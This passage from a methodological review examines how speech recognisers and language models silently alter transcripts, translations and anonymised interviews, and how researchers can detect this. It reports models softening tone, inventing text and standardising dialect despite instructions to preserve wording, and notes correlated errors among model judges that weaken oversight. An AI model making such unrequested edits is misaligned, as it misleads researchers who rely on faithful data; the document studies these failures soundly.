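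A missing filler can also distort measures of silence. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, compared how 78 university learners of German spoke with a classmate and with an AI partner. They took all their fluency measures from automatic transcripts with a time stamp on each word, and counted any gap of at least 0.3 seconds within a turn as a pause. If the recogniser leaves out an "ähm", the time it took becomes part of the gap and counts as silence. Their transcripts did keep at least some fillers, so this risk may not have affected their results much.

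Removing repetitions would ruin a study of stuttering. It could also affect a study of anger, because people repeat words for emphasis. "They never, never listen" is stronger than "they never listen", and a model has to guess whether the second "never" was a stumble.

Self-repairs matter to anyone studying memory or self-censorship. In the invented sentence, "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" shows that the patient was briefly unsure of the day, which would interest a researcher studying how reliably people recall appointments. Removing a self-repair is more troubling when a respondent says "the illegals, I mean, the migrants". If the system keeps only "the migrants", a study of prejudice loses the term the respondent used first.

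Keeping only the last version when speakers correct themselves is a value-laden edit. People who correct themselves out of politeness nearly always choose a politer word, so this rule will make transcripts politer on average.

### Dialect grammar

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate, which compares it with a reference transcript that people have made or checked:

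word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the reference

If the reference transcript says "the nurse ain't tell me nothing" and the system writes "the nurse didn't tell me anything", two of the six words differ and the error rate is 33%. If the people who made the reference also standardised the grammar, the error rate is zero. Unless the reference kept the dialect, a low error rate is therefore not evidence that the system keeps it.

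Some of the damage happens during speech recognition. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) studied interviews with 68 speakers from Washington, DC. Reduced pronunciations, such as "tes'" for "test" or "goin'" for "going", raised the error rate by two to four percentage points, whether or not the recogniser used a separate language model to choose likely words.

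Mojarad and Tang's larger study, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), also covered grammar. They ran five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from eight collections of interviews. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Reducing a cluster of consonants, as in "tes'", mostly led to errors in that one word. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, but neither feature clearly made the other's effect worse.

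Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Most of the five systems were small or old, so the effects may differ in size in current systems. But Mojarad and Tang cite an evaluation of 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

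When a speaker says "she happy", a transcription system might standardise her grammar by writing "she is happy", or it might mishear her. An error rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Either error would harm a study of how often people leave out "is", but only the first would make dialect speakers look more standard than they are.

The cleaning step could add to the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six models with downloadable weights on the openings of tweets in African American English. For all six, a continuation in standard English was more predictable than one in dialect. In every model, the preference for standard English was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody", which resemble the patient's "ain't tell me nothing".

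When the models had to choose between the two continuations, Phi-4 picked the standard one 60% of the time. Gemma-3 seemed to be an exception, picking the dialect one 63% of the time, but that fell to 43% on a separate set of 2,000 pairs in the same study. The models were continuing tweets, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model would standardise a transcript.

Some products standardise speech by design. Alibaba tested its recogniser on 16 Chinese dialects and reports an average character error rate of 9.4%. For seven dialects, including Cantonese and Sichuanese, the system had to transcribe the dialect itself. For the other nine, including Shanghainese and Hakka, it had to translate the speech into natural Mandarin, and the evaluation penalised leftover dialect. Alibaba discloses this, but a sociolinguist who saw only the 9.4% could easily assume that the transcripts for all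 16 dialects preserve dialect grammar.

### Learners and bilingual speakers

A learner of Spanish may say "yo gusta la playa" instead of "me gusta la playa" ("I like the beach"). If a speech recogniser writes the correct form, researchers studying how people acquire this construction will conclude that the learner has mastered it. If it transcribes a bilingual speaker's "voy a la store" as "voy a la tienda", researchers studying when people switch languages will miss a switch.

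In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately recognisers transcribe such speech. They used seven online Spanish sessions, totalling about three and a half hours, in which English-speaking learners talked with instructors or tutors. Their reference transcripts deliberately kept the learners' non-standard forms. The table gives word error rates in percent.

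| System | Instructors | Learners | Spanish-only turns | Mixed-language turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom captions | 29.0 | 54.3 | 32.3 | 47.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 28.2 | 50.9 | 31.0 | 44.8 |
| MOSS, adapted to these classes | 13.5 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 21.4 |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 12.8 | 22.9 | 14.1 | 20.4 |

The best system, Meta's Muse, transcribed both instructors and learners more accurately and reduced the gap between their error rates from 25 percentage points to 10. But it still made about 1.8 times as many errors per word on learners' speech as on instructors', almost the same ratio as Zoom's captions.

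These rates count recognisers' grammar corrections together with ordinary mishearing. Kellert and colleagues cite other studies that found recognisers replacing learners' forms with the presumed correct ones, but they did not count such replacements themselves. They lowered the MOSS recogniser's overall error rate from 26.5% to 16.4% by training it further on only 15.6 hours of hand-corrected class recordings. Adding larger collections of bilingual or learner speech from other settings did not lower it further.

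In the German study, Scheinberg and colleagues measured whether learners picked up grammatical patterns from their conversation partner, such as the case that follows a preposition. German-speaking team members reviewed every transcript for speaker labels and coherence but did not systematically correct individual words. If the speech recogniser changed a learner's "mit der Mann" to the correct "mit dem Mann" ("with the man"), the learner would seem to have picked up a pattern she had not used. Comparing the same learners with a human and an AI partner would cancel this error if it occurred equally in both conversations, but that is uncertain because the human conversations took place face to face or on Zoom and the AI ones in a web application.

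### Invented and overcorrected text

Speech recognisers sometimes write words that nobody said. In 2024, Draxler and colleagues had the impression that version 3 of OpenAI's Whisper did this more than version 2, and they stayed with the older version. Developers now train recognisers to avoid this. Alibaba, for example, penalised its recogniser for invented passages in proportion to their length, though its report has no figure for how many remain.

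A language model that corrects the transcript afterwards can reintroduce the problem. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) tested DeepSeek v2 on transcripts of Mandarin speech, first with a plain request for correction and then with added steps, including one to look for errors before correcting them and one to verify the answer. The figures are errors per 100 characters.

| Transcript | Wrong | Missing | Added | Total |
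|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | 4.65 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 5.06 |
| After plain correction | 9.76 | 4.56 | 38.76 | 53.10 |
| After correction with all the steps | 4.00 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 4.69 |

Plain correction made the transcripts about ten times worse, mostly by adding text. Some of the additions may have been the model's own commentary, which a reader would notice at once. DeepSeek v2 is also old, and a current model would be very unlikely to fail this badly.

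The last row is more relevant to current practice. The full procedure lowered the total error rate, which is the usual measure of success, but missing and added characters were both still about two thirds more common than in the uncorrected transcript. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) likewise concludes that the overall word error rate hides the damage done by correctors that don't have access to the audio.

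Some of this damage comes from language models replacing a speaker's words with more common or more grammatical ones. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) studied people with speech disorders. In one example, the recogniser correctly wrote "cub bear teased his papa", but the language model changed "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" were 61 times as common as forms of "tease" in the training data, which fits the explanation that models favour likely wording. In another sentence, the model changed "what" to the more grammatical "what's". The model left both words unchanged when the prompt included information about the recogniser's confidence.

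Correction can also work well. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) found that GPT models substantially improved transcripts of West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. They also improved transcripts of recordings that were not public, so they probably hadn't simply memorised the correct transcripts. Qwen3 rarely changed anything when given the same task. So a team that reports only "we corrected the transcripts with a language model" could have edited them heavily or hardly at all.

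### The case for cleaning

Verbatim transcripts are inconvenient for many studies. Someone looking for themes in 40 interviews wants to read quickly, and fillers like "um" and repetitions like "I, I" rarely matter to the analysis. Draxler and colleagues say that many research purposes need a clean, punctuated transcript.

Disfluencies can also harm later automatic analysis. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) studied Hindi, Bengali and Marathi speech. About 30% of the sentences that two modern speech recognisers produced from real conversations contained a filler, repetition, false start or self-repair. Leaving these in lowered machine translation quality by 2 to 4.7 BLEU points and question-answering accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale.

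If older respondents hesitate more and a team automatically translates everyone's answers with the hesitations left in, the older respondents' translations will probably be worse. That would be differential error, which removing dialect also produces. Cleaning a copy for the translation software and keeping the verbatim transcript for other uses would avoid both problems.

Kumar and colleagues built a system for cleaning transcripts of speech. One model marks the disfluent words, and a language model then rewrites the sentence without them. Training penalizes the language model for reproducing words known to be disfluent. Cleaning the text recovered most of the lost performance in translation and question answering.

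The marking was less reliable on real speech than on artificial test sentences that native speakers had edited. In real Bengali transcripts, about 14% of the words marked as disfluent were not, and only a third of the sentences were labelled entirely correctly. For Hindi, these figures were 4% and 63%. A team that cleaned interviews in both languages could therefore wrongly delete more of the Bengali speakers' words. Kumar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some self-repairs may help language models understand a question, which is a reason not to delete them all.

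The 30% figure also shows why researchers can't count hesitations in ordinary automatic transcripts. Recognisers remove some disfluencies and keep others, so the count depends on the software as well as the speaker.

### Forbidding changes to the speech

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to change the speech. *EuroSpeech* (Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) does this in matching recordings from 22 European parliaments with the official transcripts, to produce training data for speech recognisers. Many transcripts were PDF files full of speaker names, timestamps and procedural notes. In an optional step, Gemini Flash 2.0 removes these, with the instruction "do not alter the spoken text".

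Pfisterer and colleagues tested the cleaning step on one German session. They compared each short stretch of the official transcript with Whisper's transcription of the recording. The median character error rate was 9.7% with the model's cleaning and 12.3% with standard text extraction.

The test shows that cleaning helped match text to audio, but not whether the model followed the instruction. Ten seconds of speech is roughly 150 characters, so an error rate of 9.7% means about 15 characters differ. Those could easily include a milder word substituted for an insult. The error rate would even fall if the model changed the official wording to something closer to Whisper's.

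Because the task consists only of deletions, a short script could provide a better check by listing any words in the cleaned page that don't appear in the same order in the original PDF text. Other cleaning tasks need a comparison with a verbatim sample. The omission probably matters little for training speech recognisers, since users can discard segments that match the audio poorly. It would matter to a political scientist who used the cleaned text to count insults in parliament. She would also have to remember that official transcripts are often not verbatim.

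To preserve the speech, Kellert and colleagues had human transcribers correct Zoom's captions and keep learners' mistakes wherever they could understand them. Because the captions might have influenced the transcribers, other annotators transcribed some of the audio without seeing any software output. They were told to write what they heard without correcting, translating or smoothing it, to leave English and Spanish words where they occurred, and to mark unclear speech instead of guessing.

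The two kinds of transcript agreed on 92% of the words in a 5.6-minute sample. Kellert and colleagues take this as evidence that correcting the captions introduced no systematic differences, but the agreement rate doesn't show how the transcripts differ. The other 8% could be harmless variation or could include learners' mistakes that the captions had already corrected. The sample is so short that the disagreements probably come to a few dozen words, so someone could count by hand how many are changes toward standard Spanish.

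## Anonymising texts by rewriting them

Before researchers share interviews or survey answers, they usually have to remove whatever could identify the people in them. This used to mean replacing names. Newer methods use a language model to rewrite any passage that might identify the speaker. This protects people better but can also remove facts the study is about.

### Placeholders

*Textwash* (Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes, 2022) introduced a free program that replaces identifying words with numbered placeholders. An encoder, a model that classifies text, labels each word as a first name, location, occupation, date and so on, or as harmless. A simple rule then replaces each identifying word with its category and a number, and reuses that number whenever the word appears again. "Joe Biden is the current president of the United States" becomes "[firstname1] [lastname1] is the current [occupation1]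 of the [location1]".

The program leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and readers can see each gap. But it also replaces gendered pronouns and occupations, so it would be a poor choice for a study of how patients talk about male and female doctors.

Anonymising film reviews with Textwash lowered a classifier's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones by only 0.84 percentage points. This is an easy test, since names rarely determine whether a review is positive. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the anonymised reviews, which can hide consistent changes to the text.

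In another test, people who read anonymised descriptions identified about 18% of the very famous subjects but only 2% of the lesser-known ones. Language models that can search the web are a more serious threat. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extends the attack to the whole dataset and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%, though the dataset has no list of true identities to check the matches against. A scientist who describes an unusual project can be easy to find even if the transcript contains no names.

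### An attacker and an editor

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, use one model to guess a writer's age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth from a text, and to explain which clues it used. A second model then removes those clues or makes them vaguer. The process repeats on each new version until the first model can't guess anything or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

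In one synthetic example, a school principal praises Belgian beer and uses "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes". The attacker guesses South Africa. The editor changes "yebo" to "indeed" and "Belgian beers" to "international beers", and the attacker's next guesses are the United States, Canada and Australia.

GPT-4 correctly guessed 87% of the authors' known attributes from the original text of real Reddit comments, and 66% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the comments. After five rounds of the loop, in which GPT-4 also did the editing, it correctly guessed 42%.

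Later methods build on this loop. Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, trained a small model to play both roles on a user's own device, so users don't have to send private text to an outside company. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to limit how much of the text changes. In their system, AURA, a model with web search first works out which details would identify the speaker. AURA then uses a version of Staab and colleagues' loop to find the passages that need changing and blanks them out, leaving the rest of the transcript as it was. A model proposes several ways to fill the blanks, and the system picks the safest, using loss of content mainly to break ties.

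Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a search agent had already managed to identify. They also checked which facts a reader could still recover about the speakers, such as their occupation, and about what they said on using AI.

| Method | Still identified (of 53) | Facts about AI use kept | Facts about the speaker kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio (masks names and similar details) | 26–40 | 97.7% | 97.9% |
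| One short request to a model | 11–18 | 97.7% | 88.8% |
| One detailed request to a model | 23–33 | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10–12 | 95.9% | 67.4% |
| AURA, one of the best versions | 2–7 | 97.5% | 75.0% |

The ranges cover three attacking models, all weaker than today's best. Textwash might also have done better than Presidio, since it masks more kinds of detail.

The results in the table are encouraging for a study of how people use AI, because every method kept nearly all of the material on AI use. They are much less encouraging for a study of how that use differs between occupations.

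### Hiding the author's style

A text's style can also identify its author. Ordinary polishing hides some of that style by accident, but *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for hiding it on purpose. A model reads five texts by the same person and describes that person's typical sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites the person's other texts to suppress those habits while keeping the content.

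Rewriting the texts lowered an authorship classifier's F1 score from 66 to 26 out of 100 on blogs and from 77 to 21 on Google reviews. When Khan and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its score rose only to 35, so most of the loss did not come from a mismatch between the classifier and the new style.

The method changes tone deliberately, so a change of tone is not a silent edit. But it also changes content. In the study's example, a blogger's article "on human stupidity" becomes a piece "about human behavior patterns". Khan and colleagues present this rewrite as a success because the classifier no longer recognised the author, but a researcher studying contempt would disagree because the rewrite removes the blogger's reference to stupidity.

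Describing the tone may not be necessary. On the reviews, a profile containing only sentence length hid the authors as well as the full profile did. However, the two sets of rewrites were about equally similar to their sources, so the model probably reworded just as much with the shorter profile. Leaving tone out of the profile therefore does not guarantee that the rewrite preserves it.

### "My husband" and "my partner"

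The eight attributes that Staab and colleagues try to hide could all be background questions in a social survey. Hiding them puts anonymisation in basic conflict with measurement. Social scientists ask about age, work, family and birthplace because these shape people's lives, which is also why they help to identify people. Faith and dialect aren't among the eight, but an editor will remove them too if they point to a place, as "yebo" did.

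Staab and colleagues told the editor that it may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I", because it should generalise and never invent. This is a sensible rule for privacy, and "partner" is true of any husband. But the edit removes the fact that the couple is married, the husband's gender and a strong clue to the speaker's gender.

Suppose a study compares 100 married people with 100 unmarried people who live with a partner, and finds that 30% of the married and 50% of the unmarried describe arguments about money. Another researcher receives only the anonymised interviews, and the model has changed "husband" or "wife" to "partner" in half of the married people's interviews. If she sorts people by these words, she will count 50 married people as unmarried. In her "unmarried" group, 65 of 150 people, or 43%, will describe arguments, and the gap will shrink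 from 20 points to about 13. If the model had changed the word in every married person's interview, she could not have made the comparison.

The same instructions also allow the editor to shorten "my husband and I" to "I" on the grounds that this only removes information, but the edit can also add a false implication. "My husband and I decided to sell the house" reports a joint decision, while "I decided to sell the house" suggests that the speaker decided alone. In a study of who makes the decisions in a marriage, this edit would introduce an error into the data.

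Researchers can partly avoid the problem by telling the model which variable they need. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) does this for occupation in celebrity biographies. A classifier could identify the occupation in 99.6% of the source texts, 92.0% of those anonymised with Staab and colleagues' loop, and 96.0% of those anonymised with the new method. With either method, the attacker still identified about 53% of the people.

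This works if the team knows its research question in advance. It helps less with a public dataset, because later users may want to study religion or divorce, and every variable the team keeps gives an attacker another clue.

### Changes that protect nobody

When a team asks a model to change "husband" to "partner" and reports the change, the loss of detail is intended. But models that anonymise texts also make changes that nobody requested and that do little or nothing to protect privacy.

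In another synthetic example from Staab and colleagues, someone who grew up in Stockholm writes that "winters were freaking brutal". The model changes this to "the cold season was definitely noticeable". Some vagueness is reasonable, since harsh winters are a clue to where the person lived, but "the weather was freaking brutal" would have hidden the cold and kept the complaint. The model had instructions to change as little as possible and preserve the meaning, so the milder tone is a silent edit.

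Li and colleagues found that Staab and colleagues' loop rewrites whole sentences to remove the first person. "I began doing computer simulations" became "computer simulations were conducted". The new sentence omits who did the work, which would matter in a study of how people take credit or responsibility.

AURA also made some errors. Where a speaker credited an idea to a supervisor, it wrote "colleague". Hiding the fact that the speaker was a student is a legitimate aim, but the edit also turned a superior into an equal. "Someone I worked with" would have hidden the speaker's status without misstating the relationship.

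A short, plain request may be the riskiest way to anonymise a text with a language model. Li and colleagues had people compare rewritten passages with their sources, and they found false information in half of the 16 passages produced by such a request, compared with 13% of the 122 produced by AURA. Sixteen passages are far too few for a precise rate, but the result still matters because many researchers would probably write a similar request.

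### The anonymisation gap

Removing a name can also change how a reader understands the words that remain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, studied this in finance, where researchers anonymise texts for a different reason. If a language model recognises a company, its predictions may draw on training data about what happened to the company later, and so look better than they are.

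The study's example is a company that lays off 10,000 people. This is bad news at a struggling shop chain but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. After anonymisation, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from transcripts of companies' conference calls. They gave it each transcript in its original form and in two anonymised forms, one with placeholders and one paraphrased by a language model. The estimates based on the original transcripts predicted actual downgrades better than those based on the anonymised ones. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

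The study describes the relation between the two scores with a simple equation:

A = ρR + u

R is the score from the original text and A the score from the anonymised text, both standardised. Their correlation, ρ, measures how much of the signal generally survives anonymisation, and u is the effect specific to one document. If ρ is 0.8 and a call originally scored 1.5, we would expect an anonymised score of 1.2. If the actual score is 0.2, then u is −1.0, and something about this call has changed a lot. The "anonymization gap" estimates the size of u by taking the absolute difference between the two scores after adjusting for the general weakening. Anonymised scores predicted downgrades less well for calls with a large gap.

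A team can calculate the gap without knowing any outcomes, so in principle it could also calculate it for hostility scores from interviews and use the result to identify which transcripts to reread.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model to quote the evidence for its ratings. Missing or different evidence explained about 41% of the lost predictive power. The other 59% came from cases where the model quoted the same passage but judged it differently, so checking that an important sentence is still there is not enough.

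Something similar could happen in interviews. The meaning of "I never go to [ORGANISATION_1] any more" depends on whether the organisation is a mosque or a betting shop. But the financial result may not apply to interviews, and a difference between the original and anonymised scores isn't always a sign that anonymising made the score worse. Knowing the company helps to predict its credit rating, whereas knowing a respondent's name might lead a coder to rate the same complaint as more hostile because of the speaker's apparent ethnicity. In that case, the anonymised score would be better.

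### Would the usual measures notice?

Papers on anonymisation generally report how "useful" the text remains, but Yang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for mostly judging the quality of the text rather than the results of analysing it. Many of these measures would miss a change in attitude or voice.

One common measure is word overlap with the source. Suppose an answer has 100 words, ten of which identify the speaker. If the model replaces only those ten, about 90% of the words still match. The score is the same if it replaces nine of them and also changes "crooks" to "dishonest". Shao and colleagues use such measures together with ratings by language models.

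Human ratings can also fail to reflect changes in tone. Staab and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how well anonymised texts preserved the original meaning. The top score allowed differences in expression, so a rater could give it to a softened answer. Even so, the average score fell from 0.79 after one round of editing to 0.67 after three.

Khan and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity and treated lower values as better. Their rewriting cut the perplexity of the reviews from 99 to 53. For a linguist, this drop is a warning sign because it means the rewritten text was more predictable than what people had written.

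The facts that Li and colleagues checked are closer to what researchers need. They include expressions of trust and distrust in AI, and the checking model had instructions to reject evidence weaker than the original, so it might detect a softened opinion. It would probably not detect the missing "I" in "computer simulations were conducted" if the fact about simulations remained.

Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, used small models on their own computer to anonymise interviews from two workplace studies, then compared analyses of the original and anonymised texts. Coding by theme agreed more than 92% of the time. Sentiment was more easily affected, and heavy use of placeholders or deletions distorted it. Rewriting preserved it better, with 94.8% agreement.

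But one of their example rewrites would worry a researcher interested in status at work. "Only I and the senior developer were allowed to test the prototype game" became "A limited number of staff were selected to test the pilot system." The new version keeps the theme but removes the speaker and any hint of privilege or resentment.

### Does privacy justify the distortion?

One could reply that protecting the speakers justifies these changes. People who describe an illness or criticise their employer could suffer real harm if someone identified them, and a slightly worse dataset harms nobody in the same way. The attacks on Anthropic's interviews show that the danger is real. If the choice is between publishing "my partner" and exposing the speaker, publishing "my partner" is clearly right.

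This justifies distortion in the published version, but it usually doesn't justify measuring from that version, because the team that ran the interviews normally has the source texts and permission to analyse them. The team can code hostility or marital status first and anonymise afterwards. If privacy rules forbid sending the source texts to an outside company, a local model or a human coder can code them.

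Privacy also doesn't justify edits that protect nobody. But tone sometimes does identify people, as Khan and colleagues' classifiers show. An attacker needs other writing by the same person to identify them by style, so the risk is serious for a blogger and much smaller for a patient who has never published anything.

Publishing scores alongside the anonymised texts lets other researchers use measurements of the original texts. But they can't check those scores against the original words, and a column for marital status or occupation would restore the clues that the editing removed.

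Placeholders are probably the better choice if the main risk is that a casual reader recognises a name. However, they offer little protection against a determined search, and Adeseye and colleagues' results suggest that they can confuse sentiment software.

Restricted access keeps more of the data intact. An archive can hold the source texts and let approved researchers read them under a confidentiality agreement, while the public gets a more heavily edited version. The UK Data Service, which archives much of Britain's social research, offers this kind of controlled access. It also tells researchers to mark replacements clearly (for example, with brackets), keep a secure log of them and retain the unedited text.

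When a model rewrites a whole interview, someone has to compare the two versions to produce such a log. AURA produces most of this log automatically, because it records the original words behind each blank. Li and colleagues suggest that a data manager could use only this first step and then fill the blanks by hand. She could then decide for each "husband" whether the word needs to be removed.

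## Finding the edits and correcting for them

A team that has kept its source texts can find silent edits by applying the same measure to each source text and its transformed version, then studying the differences. This paired comparison doesn't require knowing why the model made an edit, and much of it can run automatically. If the edits matter, hand-checking a modest number of texts is often enough to correct the results.

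### Comparing the two versions

Suppose a polling team has used a model to correct the spelling in 10,000 answers about local hospitals and now wants to measure how hostile patients are toward staff.

The first step is to save every answer exactly as it arrived, with a number that links it to its transformed version. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends also archiving the exact prompts, the raw outputs, the model version and the date, because providers can update a model without notice. Without these records, the team can't rerun a suspicious batch.

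Next, a script aligns the two versions of each answer and lists every word the model deleted, added or replaced. If "crooks" became "dishonest" 40 times and the reverse never happened, sorting the list by frequency will put that change near the top. The script can hide spelling corrections by skipping replaced words that aren't in a dictionary, but this would also hide changes to slang and dialect words, so someone should look through the skipped words.

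The team then applies its own codebook or classifier to both versions. Human coders shouldn't know which version they are reading. It also helps to have them code some source texts twice, to measure how much their scores vary when the text hasn't changed.

In addition to the average change in their style scores, Sourati and colleagues compared the variance before and after rewriting. They used Levene's test, which checks whether two sets of scores are equally spread out. This test treats the original and rewritten texts as unrelated samples, so a test designed for pairs would usually detect smaller falls in variance.

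The fourth step is to test whether the changes differ between groups. If hostility fell by an average of 0.3 points among 200 dialect speakers and 0.1 points among 200 other respondents, the difference of −0.2 estimates the group shift, d, in the error model. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for d is about −0.32 to −0.08.

Running the same test on only the most hostile answers can mislead. An answer that scored 3 partly because a coder overrated its hostility will tend to score lower the second time, even if the model did not change it. The answers coded twice show how large this effect is.

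Finally, people read a random sample of pairs side by side to estimate how often each kind of edit occurs. They should also read the pairs with the largest score changes, but report these separately, because a sample selected for large changes can't be used to estimate rates.

### Comparing translations

A list of changed words is useless for a translation, so the best check is to have bilingual coders rate the source texts and translations, ideally with different coders reading the two versions of an answer. Using parallel measures, such as a Spanish hostility classifier and an English one, takes less work. Any gap between their scores could come from the classifiers instead of the translation, so the team needs some trusted human translations to calibrate them.

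Translating the text back into the original language allows a word-by-word comparison, but the result is hard to interpret. The second translation can itself soften the wording, or it can turn a milder word back into the original insult and hide the fact that the first translation softened it.

Skórski combined four automatic checks on his Polish translations. Besides the model judge and the classifiers, he used LaBSE, a network that represents sentences from many languages as comparable lists of numbers. The similarity between each post and its translation averaged 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated pairs. He also tested whether posts that resembled each other in English still did in Polish. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the translations scored 0.86 overall but 0.81 for the hate speech set.

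That lower score is a reason to look more closely at the hate speech translations, especially since the judge found no problems in 94% of those it checked. Skórski attributes the low score to paraphrased African American English. The measure can't show whether the paraphrases were also milder, but a bilingual coder could tell by reading them.

### What the automatic methods miss

Edit distance counts how many words or characters have to change to turn one version of a text into the other. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of edits, so changing "all politicians" to "many politicians" counts as one replaced word, the same as correcting "teh" to "the".

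Word lists detect the loss of particular words, so they work well for swearing. They miss hostility expressed in ordinary words, and they also miss changes within a category. If "hate" and "dislike" are both on the list of negative words, replacing one with the other leaves the count unchanged.

Classifiers use more of the text, but their scores can shift just because they were trained on unpolished writing. They also misclassify many individual texts. Ferrara and colleagues trained six traditional classifiers on their linguists' ratings of offensive language. The best reproduced the average softening more closely than any of the six language models did, but none classified more than 55% of sentences correctly. Such a classifier may be accurate enough to estimate an average shift, but not to identify which answers were softened.

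Embedding similarity is the method most likely to give false reassurance. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings (their lists of numbers), a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Texts with similar wording and subject matter have embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, even if one text contradicts the other. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence said that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

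Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why similarity checks so often miss reversed meanings. Reversing a sentence usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In his test texts, reversed sentences shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original and faithful restatements about 6%. He tested a working system designed to flag rewritten instructions that had drifted from their original meaning, using a similarity score below 0.60 as the sign of drift. It missed all 56 damaging changes, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

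The system was especially poor at ranking changes of quantity and changes from "must" to "should". These changes closely resemble the edits that matter in survey answers, such as "all" becoming "many".

Frias used small sets of instructions and hypotheses, not interviews, with ten pairs for each condition in the main experiment. The two best embedding networks still ranked reversals and paraphrases correctly 79% to 90% of the time when both shared equally many words with the original. But no single cut-off worked across texts with different amounts of rewording. A low similarity score is therefore a good reason to read a pair, while a high one is weak evidence that the stance survived. This is why most of the rewrites by Sourati and colleagues could score above 0.95 while their style converged.

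### Using another model as the judge

A language model can check thousands of pairs of original and edited texts and detect changes that a word list cannot, such as an omitted accusation. But it may share the editing model's norms. If both treat "dishonest" as an adequate paraphrase of "crooks", the checking model will not flag the edit. Several of the small models that rated Ferrara and colleagues' paraphrases missed much of the softening.

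A panel of judges helps less than one might hope. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of softened answers. All three will miss the same answer only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they have identical blind spots.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors among models judging which of two responses was better, including in panels that mixed providers and prompts. None of these studies examined edited interviews, but there is little reason to expect models' judgments about tone to be more independent.

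A model judge is still useful if the team first tests it on pairs that people have coded. The team should ask it narrow questions, such as "Does the second version leave out an insult?", instead of asking it to rate overall faithfulness.

### Testing for shifts between categories

Many codebooks sort answers into categories. Bowker's test checks whether answers move between any two categories more in one direction than the other. It extends McNemar's test, which handles two categories, to any number.

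Suppose coders rate the hostility of 500 answers before and after cleaning:

| Source text | Transformed: none | Transformed: mild | Transformed: severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 10 | 1 |
| Mild | 30 | 110 | 4 |
| Severe | 5 | 16 | 44 |

If coding errors alone caused the changes, about as many answers should move from mild to none as from none to mild, and the same goes for every other pair of categories. The test adds up the imbalances:

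χ² = sum over all pairs of categories of (moves one way − moves the other way)² / (moves both ways)

Here that is (30 − 10)²/40 + (5 − 1)²/6 + (16 − 4)²/20, or 19.9. With three pairs of categories, anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. Ferrara and colleagues used four categories, for which the threshold is 12.6, and their result was 138.3.

A significant result shows that the movement is lopsided, but researchers have to check the table to see its direction. The test also misses softening within a category, since an answer that loses two of its three insults may still count as severe. It doesn't compare groups either. A team that finds a significant shift for dialect speakers and no significant shift for other people hasn't shown that the two shifts differ, and has to test that difference directly.

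### Two probes

Real answers contain so many things that it can be hard to tell which one caused an edit. Two kinds of test text make this easier.

The simplest test is to give the model text that needs no change. If the task is to correct spelling, the team sends the model correctly spelled answers, including rude and ungrammatical ones, and counts how many come back different. Every difference is an unrequested edit, so no coder has to judge which edits were requested. *Reviser* (2026) includes a test of this kind. It also reports that three small instruction-tuned models rewrote almost every input in its editing tests.

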